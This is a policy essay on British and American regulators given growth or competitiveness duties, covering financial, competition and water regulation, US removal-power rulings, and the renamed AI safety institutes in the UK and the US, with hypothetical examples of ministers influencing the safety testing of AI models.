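Carrigan's mixed agencies ran grants, loans or research alongside their regulatory work. British governments have mostly taken a milder approach, telling regulators to consider growth or to advance it as a secondary objective. These regulators are not asked to build up an industry, and they remain legally separate from ministers. Parliament tried this first in finance and later extended a version of it to around sixty regulators, including those for nuclear and aviation safety.

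### London's competitive position before 2008

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated British banks, insurers and markets from 2001 until 2013. Its four legal objectives covered confidence in the financial system, public understanding of finance, consumer protection and financial crime. It also had to consider several other matters, including the desirability of keeping Britain competitive in finance.

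In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, and a year later the government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland. Critics have since blamed the competitiveness duty for making the FSA too gentle with banks. The FSA partly supported this view in its 2011 report on the Royal Bank of Scotland, accepting that its supervision had responded to political pressure for a "light touch". It also blamed a mistaken belief, common at the time, that the financial system was stable. An earlier internal audit of its work on Northern Rock found more ordinary failings, such as too few supervisors and too little oversight by managers.

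The duty probably wasn't necessary for lenient supervision. Ministers who wanted light supervision could have pressed for it anyway, and large American banks also failed in 2008 under regulators with different legal duties. But the duty may have made leniency easier to defend. Officials had to consider London's standing before requiring a bank to hold more capital, and they could cite the statute if they left the bank alone.

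Parliament dropped the competitiveness duty when it replaced the FSA in 2013. Like Japan's reforms after Fukushima, the change is evidence of what legislators thought had gone wrong, but they may have been mistaken.

### A secondary objective for finance

Two regulators took over most of the FSA's work. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers can survive losses. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. In 2023, Parliament gave both a competitiveness duty that was stronger than the FSA's have-regard duty. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Section 25*, the FCA must, "so far as reasonably possible", act in a way that advances competitiveness and growth as a secondary objective.

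The PRA's version, now part of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, is "facilitating" the international competitiveness of the UK economy and its growth in the medium to long term. Both goals are subject to alignment with relevant international standards, so the PRA can't use them to justify weaker capital rules than the main financial centres have agreed. The long horizon is also a safeguard, because a rule that lets banks lend more this year but makes a collapse more likely could harm growth as well as safety.

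But the wording also names the financial services sector "in particular". This makes the objective closer to a promotional mandate than a general duty to support growth would be, because a bank can complain that a rule harms the sector even if the rule benefits the rest of the economy.

Some of the MPs who examined the bill in 2022 wanted a stronger growth objective. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 24*, Craig Tracey said he would prefer to make it a primary objective, and another MP worried that other objectives might overshadow it and everyone would forget it. Parliament kept it secondary, but *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Section 26* required each regulator to report twice to the Treasury on how it had complied.

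### Faster approvals and lighter rules

The FCA's *Secondary international competitiveness and growth objective statement* set out the drivers of productivity behind its approach and the metrics it would report. Speed is one of the easiest things to report. In April 2026 the FCA and PRA announced how quickly they were deciding applications to approve senior managers at financial firms. The FCA had decided 99.7% within the legal limit of three months and 94.7% within the two months the government wanted instead. The PRA's figures were 100% and 98%. Targets like these encourage effort substitution, in which regulators put more effort into speed and less into scrutiny, because it is harder to check how many applicants they should have rejected.

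The two regulators relaxed the rules on managers at the same time. Firms no longer have to certify one person several times for overlapping roles, which removes about 15% of certified roles. Many of the size thresholds for enhanced standards rose by 30%, so fewer firms have to meet those standards. The FCA also reduced protections for larger commercial customers buying insurance (Murtagh, 2026, *UK Insurance Regulation*). Most of these changes look harmless. A large company can hire a broker to read its insurance policy, and a second certificate for the same person probably protected nobody. Raising the thresholds is less clearly harmless, because some firms are now held to weaker standards than before.

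David Bailey, the PRA's head of prudential policy, said in an April 2026 speech that the growth objective had pushed the PRA to understand much better how its actions affect growth (Bailey, in *Building a banking regime for the future*). He sees growth and resilience as closely connected, because a resilient financial system avoids the heavy cost of a crisis. This is true of resilience in general, but an official can't use it to judge whether a particular capital requirement is slightly too high or too low.

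A mistake about capital would do the most damage. Bailey describes the UK banking system as twenty times leveraged, so about £5 of every £100 of its assets is the banks' own money. A loss of 5% would wipe that out. If regulators let leverage rise to 22 times, a loss of about 4.5% would be enough. The two systems would look equally safe in an ordinary year, because losses are then far smaller than either figure.

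The Treasury is also pressing for change from the Financial Policy Committee, a Bank of England body that oversees the financial system as a whole and has a secondary objective of supporting the government's economic policy. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), sent in October, the government welcomed the committee's planned reforms to leverage rules and capital buffers, asked for them "as quickly as possible" and said it expected more.

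It is hard to tell how much of this the secondary objective caused. The objective has been law since 2023, but most of these changes came after ministers took up the subject in 2025, when they removed the competition authority's chair and published a growth strategy for finance. This timing fits the prediction that regulators put more effort into an economic mandate when somebody powerful is watching, but new rules take a year or two to write, which could also explain the delay.

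### Too timid or too soft

In 2025 a House of Lords committee on financial regulation reviewed the objective in a report called *Growing pains*. It concluded that risk aversion, regulatory uncertainty and inefficiency were holding the objective back, according to Linklaters' *House of Lords Committee finds the FCA and PRA have a deeply entrenched culture…*. City AM's *City regulators' growth mandate 'pointless' without major reform* reported that the committee also thought neither regulator understood the combined burden of its rules.

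The FCA replied that it had finished or started work on most of the committee's recommendations, including faster authorisations and a "concierge service" (FIN's *FCA responds to Lords Committee report on competitiveness and growth objective*). The committee formally challenged the Treasury's reply in October 2025 (A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth* (2025)), and the Lords debated the report in March 2026 (Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2026)).

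Other critics fear that the objective weakens protection. One possible example is the FCA's decision to drop its plan to name more of the firms it was investigating. The same Lords committee had criticised the plan in its first report. Naming a firm early can warn its customers, but it can also ruin a firm that has done nothing wrong, so the public didn't clearly lose out when the FCA dropped the plan. There is also no good evidence that the FCA dropped it because of the secondary objective rather than the general outcry.

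Both complaints could be right, because a regulator can speed up its paperwork and still refuse to accept more risk. The FCA has come close to saying this is its position. Murtagh reports that the FCA is willing to support the growth agenda, but thinks it can't responsibly make meaningful cuts to its requirements unless politicians say how much harm to consumers is acceptable.

If the FCA relaxed its mortgage affordability rules, for example, more people would buy homes and more would later lose them. The law ranks consumer protection first but doesn't set an acceptable level of repossessions, so the FCA would have to choose one. It has good reason not to want that choice, because it would get the blame for the repossessions while ministers took credit for the new homeowners.

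### The growth duty

Most other national regulators have the growth duty instead. It requires them to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth alongside the protections they exist to provide. The duty comes from the Deregulation Act 2015 and took effect on 29 March 2017 (Department for Business and Trade's *Growth Duty*). The UK government's *Growth Duty Statutory Guidance* (2024) calls for faster and more proportionate decisions, but states that the duty does not legitimise non-compliance, because firms that break the rules harm honest competitors as well as the public. An inspector therefore can't ignore a dangerous machine just because the factory employs 500 people, but may have some choice about how to deal with a minor breach.

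In May 2024 the government extended the duty to Ofgem, Ofwat and Ofcom, which regulate energy, water and communications. Its *Consultation on extending Growth Duty* argued that these regulators should consider the wider economic effects of their decisions because the three sectors account for 13% of private investment in the UK.

For the first six years, nobody in government monitored what regulators did about the growth duty. Ministers had a legal power to demand annual reports but never used it, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026). When the business department asked for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 regulators sent one. The department didn't have a reliable list of the regulators the duty covered. It gave the auditors 62 names, but ten of those regulators said the duty didn't apply to them, and one no longer existed.

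The National Audit Office surveyed regulators in the summer of 2025 and got 56 responses. Forty of them (71%) said they had done something differently because of the duty. They could choose more than one answer:

| Change | Share of the 40 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board level | 60% | 24 |
| Changed governance arrangements | 38% | 15 |
| Changed decision criteria or internal reporting | 35% | 14 |
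| Started a new activity | 35% | 14 |
| Set up a new team | 15% | 6 |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% | 5 |
| Stopped an activity | 8% | 3 |

Fewer than one in ten of the regulators that responded said the growth duty had changed their regulatory decisions. The auditors didn't check the answers, and a safety regulator might be reluctant to admit that growth had affected a decision. Changing the criteria could also affect later decisions without anyone noticing. Even so, the survey suggests the duty mostly produced meetings and paperwork.

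The regulators' examples are also mild. Ofgem told the auditors that the duty had contributed to its decision to bring forward £28 billion of investment in the electricity grid. The Information Commissioner's Office launched a tool that 6,000 businesses have used to write privacy notices, which should help both growth and compliance.

### Ministers ask for more risk

In March 2025, the Treasury tried to give growth more weight by publishing an Action Plan that called for regulators to become less risk-averse. Sixteen regulators were responsible for 60 pledges in the plan, about half of which they had already announced or put in place. But the Treasury and the business department did not ask other departments to state how much risk their regulators should accept.

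In 2026, two parliamentary committees raised concerns about the government's guidance to regulators on taking risks for growth. In May, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, in *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth*, told the government to give clear guidance on trade-offs and to provide "political cover" when it wanted a regulator to be more open to risk. The Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, went further in June. In *Merging of regulators should be considered as businesses struggle with complexity*, it found that the Treasury did not know what risks it expected regulators to take or how taking them would lead to growth.

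The government announced the Regulating for Growth Bill in May 2026. According to City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*, it would give leading regulators a mandate to "prioritise growth without undermining their important core function". The regulators include the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety. "Prioritise" suggests something stronger than a duty to have regard to growth. A regulator might also weaken a protection slightly without "undermining" its core function, though a true secondary objective would not allow this. Ministers would also gain a statutory power to issue strategic steers that define what growth means for each regulator. Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* expresses doubt that the steers will achieve much.

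Regulators' caution is also only one source of the costs that businesses complain about. According to the National Audit Office, new regulations added £17 billion a year to business costs between December 2019 and August 2023, although the government of the time had promised to hold the total steady. A growth duty on the regulator can't do much about the costs that ministers chose to impose, such as the £4 billion over ten years from one set of rules on the energy efficiency of homes.

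*Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) argues that governments face constant pressure to regulate, but the cost falls on businesses, consumers and public services instead of departments' own budgets. It recommends that the government measure the full cost of its rules and stop the total from rising. In November 2026 the government appointed William Sargent to chair a restored Better Regulation Executive, which will oversee a narrower target of cutting the cost of business paperwork by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year (Business Quarter, *Government revives business regulation reform executive*, 2026). Either approach would give departments a reason to care about costs they now ignore. But a target that counts a safety rule's cost and not the accidents it prevents would also reward departments for dropping good rules.

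### Water bills and sewage

Ofwat, which controls what private water companies in England and Wales may charge, had to balance several goals long before it had a growth duty. It must protect customers, make sure companies can finance their work, secure a resilient water supply and take account of the environment. The finance duty helps the companies, but it is also partly meant to help the public, because a bankrupt company would struggle to repair its pipes.

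These goals conflict even when nobody is trying to help the industry. Other bodies, such as the Environment Agency, set many of the requirements that determine companies' costs, and Ofwat then decides how much revenue the companies can collect to cover those costs (Addleshaw Goddard's *What is the Cunliffe Report?*). Suppose a company needs £600 million to stop its treatment works from spilling sewage into a river. Spread over 30 years and two million households, the cost is £10 per household per year before interest. Ofwat can allow the full amount, which raises customers' next bills, or allow half, which keeps bills lower but may leave the river dirty for another decade.

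In October 2024 the government asked Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to lead a review of the whole water system. The Independent Water Commission published its *Final Report* (2025) the following July. Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy, notes that the commission raised concerns about the lack of a clear framework for trade-offs and a failure to consider long-term consequences. The commission also recommended that companies map their pipes, treatment works and pumping stations and assess their condition (CMS's *A change in course for the water industry* (2025)). Ofwat's problem looks much like the one in multitask theory, because water bills are easy to see while the condition of buried pipes is hard to measure and therefore easy to neglect.

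The growth duty can't explain much of this, because Ofwat had only had it for fourteen months. Moncrieff (2024), in *Ofwat's new Growth Duty*, described environmentalists' alarm that the duty could undermine Ofwat's duties to the environment and consumers. Sustainability First (2023) argued instead that Ofwat already supported growth in many of the ways the government wanted, and that one more duty wouldn't help without guidance on how to trade the duties off. The commission's findings support this second objection better.

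Water regulation is also a difficult case for the theory that separate bodies should argue for opposing causes. Britain had something like that arrangement, with the Environment Agency pressing for cleaner rivers and Ofwat controlling bills. But that approach depends on somebody deciding between them, and in *Sir Jon Cunliffe speech on the Independent Water Commission final report*, Cunliffe complained of a "government that did not give clear direction".

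The Independent Water Commission recommended a single water regulator for England, independent of government, with simpler duties and more freedom to use its judgement (CMS's *Nobody expects the Independent Water Commission*). The same day, the government agreed to abolish Ofwat. One body will then be responsible for both customers' bills and the condition of rivers, which should make it harder to blame another regulator. But the two responsibilities will still conflict, and officials may settle that conflict in private.

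Ofwat's duties sometimes help water companies, as when it allows more investment, and sometimes hurt them, as when it holds down bills. The likely result is delay and inconsistency. A duty to promote the companies would instead create pressure that nearly always favoured them, and they would have good reason to keep it up. Public-interest duties are less likely to lead to capture, but they can leave a river just as polluted because nobody decided who should pay to clean it.

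### When a milder duty turns into promotion

Nothing in the British record resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's cuts to its own safety research. The FCA and PRA do not run banks themselves, and most regulators under the growth duty told the auditors that it had not changed their decisions. A secondary objective or a "have regard" duty seems to affect a regulator differently from a mandate to promote an industry, at least while the regulator's staff only regulate.

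The FCA's concierge service goes slightly further than that. It serves firms considering setting up in Britain, some of which will need the FCA's permission to operate. If the service succeeds, the FCA will have helped attract firms that it may later have to refuse. Carrigan found this conflict in agencies that support and restrain the same target. The conflict can arise without any change to the FCA's secondary objective.

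Legal separation has also helped when ministers became involved in individual cases. In 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, tried to arrange a meeting between banking regulators and Revolut, a financial technology company waiting for its full banking licence. City AM reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, blocked the meeting because he was concerned about political interference. Few heads of regulators have as much standing as a central bank governor, and the head of a new AI regulator would have much less.

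It is too early to judge the 2026 changes to financial rules, the Regulating for Growth Bill or the single water regulator. Even the 2023 objective is little more than three years old, and any harm it does could take longer than that to appear. The FSA took on its full powers in December 2001, and the run on Northern Rock, a high-street bank, began nearly six years later.

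## What changes when ministers can steer, appoint or dismiss the regulator?

A government can change how a regulator behaves without changing its legal duties. In January 2025, ministers replaced the chair of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers and protects consumers, with someone they had picked to support growth. The CMA's statutory purpose stayed the same. A regulator's mandate therefore doesn't settle how much control ministers have over it. They can pressure a body whose only goal is safety, and a body with a growth objective can resist them, as the Bank of England did when the Chancellor took an interest in Revolut's licence.

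### Steers, codes and directions

The strategic steer is the mildest instrument. In the invented example from earlier, an AI developer's model still needs ten weeks of tests on the danger it poses to power grids. Suppose ministers have published a steer in favour of AI investment and expect the regulator to report each year on how it has followed it. The steer can't justify cancelling the tests, but the regulator's officials decide how many attacks to simulate and how much of the developer's own evidence to accept, so they could make the tests shorter and easier without anyone telling them to.

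Ministers have more influence over a regulator that needs their approval for its codes. Safety laws often impose a broad duty and leave a code of practice to explain how firms can meet it. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the Health and Safety Executive needs the Secretary of State's consent before it approves a code. A minister who disliked a code that required the power-grid tests could withhold consent for a year. Officials who expected this might leave the tests out of the draft, so there would be no refusal for anyone to find. The government recently suggested that ministers should approve changes to the CMA's main guidance. The CMA endorsed most of the other proposals in the same consultation but not that one, according to *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*, by the law firm Macfarlanes.

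Ministerial directions are binding, so statutes often limit them. The 1974 Act allows the Secretary of State to give the Health and Safety Executive general directions, but not to direct how it enforces the law in a particular case. A general direction can still decide a particular case. For example, an order to complete all reviews within eight weeks would cut short a ten-week test. Ministers can also influence a regulator without issuing a direction, because its head may give way early to avoid being publicly overruled.

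The Treasury once planned to take a strong power of this kind over two financial regulators, the FCA and PRA. In 2022 the government proposed that the Treasury should be able to make them change or withdraw a rule on a matter of significant public interest. The regulators were taking over rules that the EU had written before Brexit, and ministers argued that an elected government needed some way to step in when regulators were gaining so much power. Sam Woods, who ran the PRA, replied that financial rules would change with the government, becoming weaker under some and harsher under others. Other critics warned that this would put off the international firms that the government hoped to attract. The regulators' defenders were making Majone's argument about credible commitment on economic grounds.

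The government dropped the plan in November 2022. Under the Act Parliament passed in 2023, the Treasury can require a regulator to review a rule, but the regulator decides whether to change it.

### Budgets and jobs

A minister who controls the budget has no legal say in any particular decision, but can affect how thoroughly the regulator makes its decisions. If an AI regulator needs twelve testers to finish its power-grid tests in ten weeks, and the budget pays for eight, the tests will take fifteen weeks. The developer will then complain about the delay, and the regulator may shorten the tests. The CMA planned to have 200 people in the unit that regulates the largest technology companies. Macfarlanes reports that it has 62, 16% fewer than when the unit's new powers took effect in January 2025. There may be innocent reasons, but a unit of that size can't open as many cases as ministers once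 promised, whatever its legal powers.

Appointment is more powerful because a minister who chooses the right person doesn't need to give instructions. The minister can look for someone who already believes that ten more weeks of tests would be excessive. That person's decision would be sincere, and an inquiry into political interference would find nothing. Dismissing one head also affects the next, who will know why the last one left.

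### The competition authority's new chair

On 21 January 2025 the UK government announced that Marcus Bokkerink had resigned as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and that Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, would become interim chair. Ministers had just asked leading regulators to "tear down the barriers hindering business", according to the UK government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025). The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had a "different strategic approach" from the government (Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025)). Retail Week reported that ministers had ousted him. In his parting statement, Bokkerink warned against competition authorities becoming "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests".

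Nobody formally dismissed Bokkerink. A law that limits the grounds for dismissal helps only a chair who refuses to resign, and few people want to run an agency against the wishes of the ministers they deal with every week.

The new steer followed in May. Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government's 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA* notes that the CMA has had such steers since its creation in 2014 and that they have never been binding. The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) refers several times to the CMA's independence, partly because respondents to the draft asked for this. But it also affects individual cases, because it asks the CMA to consider growth and investment whenever it chooses which investigations to open, and "in all cases" where it is considering remedies, such as making a company sell part of its business. The CMA must report every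 year on how it has applied the steer, and publish feedback from businesses and consumers.

The CMA has since intervened in fewer mergers. In 2025 it considered 881, investigated 39 and took four of those to an in-depth second phase, according to the CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes*. The economic consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) counted eight significant outcomes that year, the fewest in 20 years, and found that a lack of mergers did not explain the drop. It thought the CMA had handled those eight cases reasonably but had opened too few investigations.

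The numbers are small, so comparisons between years can mislead. Law Society figures show that four in-depth cases finished in the year to spring 2026, against an average of almost ten a year over the previous twenty years, but there were also only four in 2010/11 and in 2014/15. Prohibitions rose to two, though one was an older case that a tribunal had sent back (Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers*).

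It is also doubtful that the change of chair caused the decline. A week before Bokkerink left, the CMA had written to the government that it was "fully supportive" of the focus on growth, according to the law firm Willkie. It had already offered to consider more flexible remedies (Macfarlanes' *Steering the course*). A second analysis by Compass Lexecon (2026) compared 2024 and 2025, taken together, with earlier years, and its conclusions didn't change when it used only 2025, after the chair's removal. Staffing could also have played a part. Liam Byrne MP said at a hearing that a budgeting error had forced the CMA to cut its staff by 10% (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority*, 2026).

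Ministers may still be responsible, since the CMA may have started to change because it could see what they wanted. There is fairly good evidence that its merger practice changed with the political mood, but only weak evidence that replacing the chair caused the change. The chair does not necessarily take part in decisions on individual cases, and an independent panel decides the in-depth ones, although the government now plans to abolish that panel.

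Gurr told the committee there had been "absolutely no interference of any kind in individual decisions" during his year in the job. He may well be right, but ministers who have chosen a chair they agree with have little reason to interfere. The committee found him independent enough to appoint but complained that he was the only candidate, a criticism the business department rejected (openDemocracy). The committee's view was not binding on ministers, who gave Gurr a five-year term on 27 February 2026.

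### Presidents and commissioners

American presidents have long had similar powers over ordinary departments. But members of independent commissions served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, that gave the White House much more control over the commissions. They now have to send significant new rules to the White House for review before publishing them, and consult it on their priorities. The White House budget office sets performance standards for the commissions' heads and can adjust how the commissions spend their money. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates, but not its supervision of banks.

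The order also gives the president and the attorney general the final word, within the executive branch, on what the law means, including safety standards that Congress left open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, but Congress never set a numerical threshold for "adequate". If the president adopted a more lenient reading, the commission's lawyers could not argue for a stricter one, though a court could still reject the president's.

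The following month, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He said her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which was not a reason the statute recognised. She sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal on such grounds. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the precedent. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The majority counted the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies as executive.

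The *Trump v. Slaughter* decision directly concerns only the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar protections against dismissal, and the president can probably now dismiss their members at will (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Trump dismissed a member of one of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025.

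The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, one of its governors, keep her job while her case continues (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the Federal Reserve's protection because of its distinct history. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower finding, that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

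An American AI regulator that licensed models or fined developers would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress could not protect its head from dismissal. Congress might be able to protect the head of an evaluator that only tested models and published the results. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that some bodies with powers of an "investigative and informative nature" may not exercise executive power at all, but it left the boundary for later cases. American law may therefore allow strong protection from dismissal only at a body that can't stop anyone from releasing a model.

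Some statutory independence remains. A commission still has to follow its statute, and a president can't make an unlawful licence lawful by replacing every member. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts.

Those last two safeguards could weaken safety if developers may release a model unless the commission objects. A commission with too few members to act couldn't object to any release, so a president who wanted light regulation could get it by dismissing members and not replacing them. If developers instead need a licence before they can release a model, the same shortage of members would block every release.

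In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong". She and Justice Gorsuch, who was in the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known the president would control them. Congress can take those powers back, but Gorsuch expected it would need enough votes to override a veto.

### Who should answer for the risk?

The majority in *Slaughter* also argued that when power is spread among officials whom nobody can remove, voters can't tell whom to blame if it is used badly. This democratic argument does not depend on the American Constitution. Roberts added that agencies insulated from the president often become more dependent on Congress, so they are not free of politics.

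The argument for ministerial control is strongest on the question of how much risk to accept. Suppose six more months of testing would cut the yearly chance of a serious attack on the power grid from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but would also delay medical software that would save 300 lives in that time. Engineers can estimate those numbers, but they can't determine from their training whether the tests are worth the delay. People who join a safety regulator are probably more cautious than the public, and the public can't vote them out as it could a government that made the choice.

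Elections are a weak check on rare disasters, though. Voters judge a government on many issues, such as taxes and schools, and a minister who takes a one-in-1,000 risk will usually have left office before anything goes wrong. The accountability argument is also much stronger for published directions than for appointments. A minister who signs and publishes a direction to release a model is clearly responsible for the consequences, whereas if the minister replaces the regulator's head with someone more accommodating, the decision is formally the new head's. The power that the Treasury gave up in 2022 was more intrusive than a change of chair, but it would have been easier to hold ministers responsible for using it.

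Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, propose a way to decide which tasks to give to politicians and which to officials. They assume that politicians want to be re-elected, while officials want to appear competent to potential employers. On these assumptions, officials are better suited to technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, especially when it is uncertain who has that ability. Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities is such a task.

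It is less clear whether ministers or officials should decide how much danger to accept. In a 2004 version of the paper, Alesina and Tabellini favoured politicians where nobody is sure what society wants, or where some people will lose from a policy and need compensation. They favoured officials where politicians are likely to be short-sighted, or where interest groups have a great deal at stake. All four conditions apply to AI, so ministers have a good claim to set the level of risk, but there is also reason to worry about how they would set it. Alesina and Tabellini also found that politicians don't always delegate the tasks they should, so a minister's wish to keep a decision is poor evidence that the minister should keep it.

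### When the threshold moves

The usual compromise is for ministers to set the acceptable level of risk and for the regulator to judge each case. At his hearing, Gurr defended a version of this in which the steer determines how much weight the CMA gives to goals such as growth and consumer protection, and independent experts decide individual cases on their merits. Another Commons committee has argued that government should decide what risk is acceptable.

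Gurr described two different rules in his own evidence. Early in the hearing, when Byrne asked about investments that would reduce competition, Gurr said the CMA should encourage as much investment as possible without harming competition or consumers. That makes avoiding harm a fixed limit, which no amount of investment can justify crossing. He later talked about weights, and if harm to consumers is one consideration to be weighed among others, enough investment can justify it.

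The same thing could happen in the middle of an AI case. Suppose ministers have decided that no developer may release a model that would "materially increase" the chance of a successful attack on the grid. Six weeks into ten weeks of testing, the regulator finds that attackers using the model succeed in 12 of 200 simulated attempts, compared with 4 of 200 without it. The minister then issues a clarification that an increase is material only if attackers succeed more often with the model than with hacking tools anyone can already buy. Attackers using those tools succeed in 13 of 200 attempts, so the model now passes.

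A minister who clarifies a definition formally sets policy for every developer, but also decides an individual application if it is the only one pending that depends on that definition. In an industry with thousands of licence applications a year, a minister could hardly know who would benefit from a change to a general rule, but a minister will nearly always know in frontier AI because only a few companies develop frontier models.

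The compromise can also fail if ministers stay silent. The testers would then have to choose whether to compare 12 with 4 or with 13, which would largely determine how much risk the public bears. The arrangement was meant to leave that value judgement to politicians. A regulator that wanted to please the minister could choose 13 without being asked.

A legislature could require that new definitions apply only to applications filed after the change. This would stop a minister from loosening a definition to help a favoured developer partway through testing. It would also stop the regulator from tightening a definition when those tests reveal an unforeseen danger, unless the law exempted stricter definitions.

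## What has happened to the British and American AI testing institutes?

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and both governments have since dropped "safety" from the name. Both institutes only evaluate models, so neither can make a developer hand one over, fix a fault or delay a release. Politicians can still influence which dangers the institutes study, which models they see and what they publish, none of which can be reliably inferred from the new names.

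### Britain drops a word and a topic

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The institute's stated purpose was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promoted the AI industry. The institute has never had its own statute, so no law gives its director a fixed term or protects its right to publish.

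The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said its staff were scientists who did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). A government statement also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*).

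The institute lost bias as a topic when it was renamed, although ministers presented the new name as a clearer label for the same work. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But when Sunak launched the institute, his government listed "social harms like bias and misinformation" among the risks it would explore, and its early work included testing whether chatbots gave biased career advice. Kyle said other parts of his department were dealing with bias.

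The British institute kept the topics that matter most to people who fear a catastrophe. In his statement, Kyle listed chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and took seriously the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In Munich he said the staff wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with the Home Office.

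This is weak evidence that an economic goal displaced safety work. Bias research does not obviously compete with data centres, and a body with fewer missions may do better at the ones it keeps. A more plausible motive is maintaining good relations with Washington. Three days before Kyle's speech, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. But the timing is only suggestive, and planning for the new name must have begun before Vance spoke.

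Ministers have also become more likely to justify the institute by its benefits for growth. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a question about risk modelling by saying that the institute worked with national security experts to ensure AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two months earlier, the government had told MPs that the institute was now coordinating an international network of testing bodies, and that this mattered because public trust is vital to adoption and brings jobs (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The network has dropped "safety" from its title too. Statements like these are at most a very mild strategic steer, because they don't change which model a tester has to test or set a growth target.

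### Deals with the companies it tests

The British government has also made agreements with AI companies that cover both investment and safety. It announced one with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the day it renamed the institute. That agreement is mainly about using AI in public services and the wider economy. In July 2025 the government signed another with OpenAI, which agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to share more technical information with the institute. Neither agreement is legally binding.

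These deals help the institute, which depends on the companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, but they also give ministers a reason to dislike bad news about a partner. The institute might, for example, find a serious fault in a model while its developer is choosing between Britain and France for a data centre. The institute has no role in that choice, but the ministers it answers to do. The government as a whole now has the conflict Carrigan described, between supporting and restraining the same companies, while the institute has it only as far as ministers pass it on.

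The October 2026 funding package tied the companies more closely to the government's safety work. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on detecting biological threats, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is putting £100 million into the lab. The credits don't go to the AI Security Institute, so they are not a fee from the companies it tests. But relying on two developers for up to twice its own spending on the lab gives the government one more reason to stay on good terms with them.

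### The American centre's new mission

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency in the Commerce Department that writes voluntary technical standards. The Biden administration announced it days after the president's October 2023 executive order on AI. Its purpose was to develop the science of testing AI for danger. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first year, far less than its British counterpart had. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

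In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed in the same agency and its testing remained voluntary, but its stated purpose changed much more than the British institute's. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would evaluate commercial AI systems, "enhance" American innovation in them, and serve as the industry's main government contact for testing. It would also represent the United States abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

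That last task makes CAISI an advocate for the companies whose models it tests. If it finds that an American model can help someone make a weapon, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify restricting the model, and CAISI is supposed to argue against foreign restrictions it considers unnecessary. Its mission is therefore close to a promotional mandate. However, CAISI is not a regulator, and its mission comes from an announcement that Lutnick or a successor could replace.

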